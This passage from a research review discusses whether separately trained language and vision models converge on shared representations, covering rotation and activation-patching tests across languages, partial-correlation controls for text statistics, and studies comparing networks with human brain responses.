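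The second test was whether a single rotation could turn one model's activations into another's. A rotation keeps all the angles between vectors, so it can line up two arrangements only if they already have nearly the same shape. Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on about 4,000 pairs of translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. For 89% of the test sentences, the nearest vector in the other model was the correct translation, compared with 0.2% without the rotation. The figure fell to 78% when they searched among all 5,000 sentences, which is still much finer agreement than broad categories alone would produce.

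The third test patched activations between models. It took the English model's activation for "France", rotated it, and inserted it into the German model in place of another country's, then measured whether the German model gave a higher probability to Paris as the capital. This worked for 85% of the pairs of countries, compared with 98% when the activation came from the German model itself and about 50% for random activations. Across five target languages, the rotated activations worked in 66% to 85% of cases.

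Zhou and colleagues describe the effect as flipping the prediction, but their score counts any increase in the probability of the new answer, however small. They also chose the starting layer for each language by how well the patch worked there. The number of country pairs, 870, equals the number of ordered pairs among 30 countries, so the effective sample is probably much smaller. The follow-up makes the choice of layer less of a concern, because with a fixed starting layer the same rotation beat random activations on all seven types of fact tested between English and German, and did so clearly on the four with the most data.

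The abstract of another Goldfish study, *Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?*, reports that patching between models works even without a rotation. This is surprising, because separately trained models have no obvious reason to use the same axes. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, activations patched in without the rotation did clearly worse than random ones. For now, the evidence for transfer through a fitted rotation is more convincing.

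The Goldfish results show that alignment requires neither shared parameters nor a translation objective, but they don't rule out shared content as a cause. Texts in two languages may include translations of the same articles, which an audit for English words would not detect. Even without translations, people everywhere write about similar things, so words for rain and umbrellas tend to occur together in most languages. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts that models trained on such texts will have similarly arranged representations. One test would be to measure how well simple word vectors built from the same texts align across languages, and whether the Goldfish models align any better.

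Training on a second language also changes how a model represents English concepts. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages, using 1,000 English concepts and 50 contrasts, such as red against white. In all 32 comparisons, the second language changed the positions of the English concepts by more than a new random start did. Random restarts are a good baseline because no two training runs give identical results. A concept such as "wedding dress" may lie nearer to red or to white depending on the other language. Two models can therefore share most of their structure and still differ reliably in the positions of particular concepts.

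### Models and people

To support the third claim, researchers need data from people, and preferably data that don't come from text. Even then, a correlation between a model and people may only show that both reflect which words occur together. One can check by asking how much of the correlation remains after accounting for a table of word associations:

remaining correlation = (r_MP − r_MT × r_PT) / √((1 − r_MT²)(1 − r_PT²))

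Here r_MP is the correlation between model and people, r_MT between model and text statistics, and r_PT between people and text statistics. If these are 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70, the correlation between model and people falls to 0.09 after controlling for text statistics. The model would still predict human judgements well, but it would add little to what text statistics already predict. A low figure wouldn't explain why human judgements match text statistics, since people may have learned some of their associations from language and put others into it.

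The largest studies of this claim use images, which avoids the problem of text. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data. The dimensions that the networks shared also best matched human brain scans. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. That suggests a common core, although it may also mean that the similarity score captures only a few broad distinctions.

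*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* covers 162 vision networks and uses images from the THINGS database. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. But many vision networks have similar designs or training images, so the 162, like related languages, count as fewer than 162 independent cases.

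In 2024 Eghbal Hosseini, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues instead chose one set of sentences and images that different networks represent similarly, and another set that they represent differently. The networks matched human brain responses better on the first set. The researchers concluded that models resemble the brain because both have converged on the same representations.

A simple model shows why the result supports their view. Suppose each network's representation is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own. The variance of a network's own part is always 1, while the variance of the shared part is 4 on high-agreement items, 1 on ordinary items and 0.25 on low-agreement items. Brain recordings contain either the shared part or one network's own part, plus other variation with a variance of 3. The expected correlations are:

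| Items | Two networks | Network and brain, if the brain has the shared part | Network and brain, if the brain has that network's own part |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Low agreement | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.45 |

The two explanations predict the same correlation with the brain on ordinary items, but opposite trends on the selected items. The real data followed the trend predicted by the first explanation. The researchers chose the items by agreement among networks, without using the brain's responses, so the selection did not guarantee this trend.

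The same trend could appear simply because high-agreement items differ from one another more obviously, for instance if they cover very different topics. Almost any two systems would then agree on them. Matching the two sets for topic, length and word frequency would help to rule this out.

The selected items also can't show how similar networks and brains are in general. In the example, the correlation is 0.68 on high-agreement items but only 0.35 on ordinary ones, so quoting the first figure as typical would nearly double the level of similarity. Averaging the figures for high- and low-agreement items gives 0.40, which is still too high. Estimating the ordinary level requires a third set of sentences, drawn at random from the kind of language the claim covers.

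Researchers still disagree about what the low-agreement items mean. A session at a neuroscience conference, CCN (2025), brought together supporters and critics of universal representation to discuss questions including whether features that networks don't share must also be absent from the brain. Such features could still be present in the brain, because one network might capture something about human language that the others miss. A study that kept only the items on which networks agree would be unlikely to find it.
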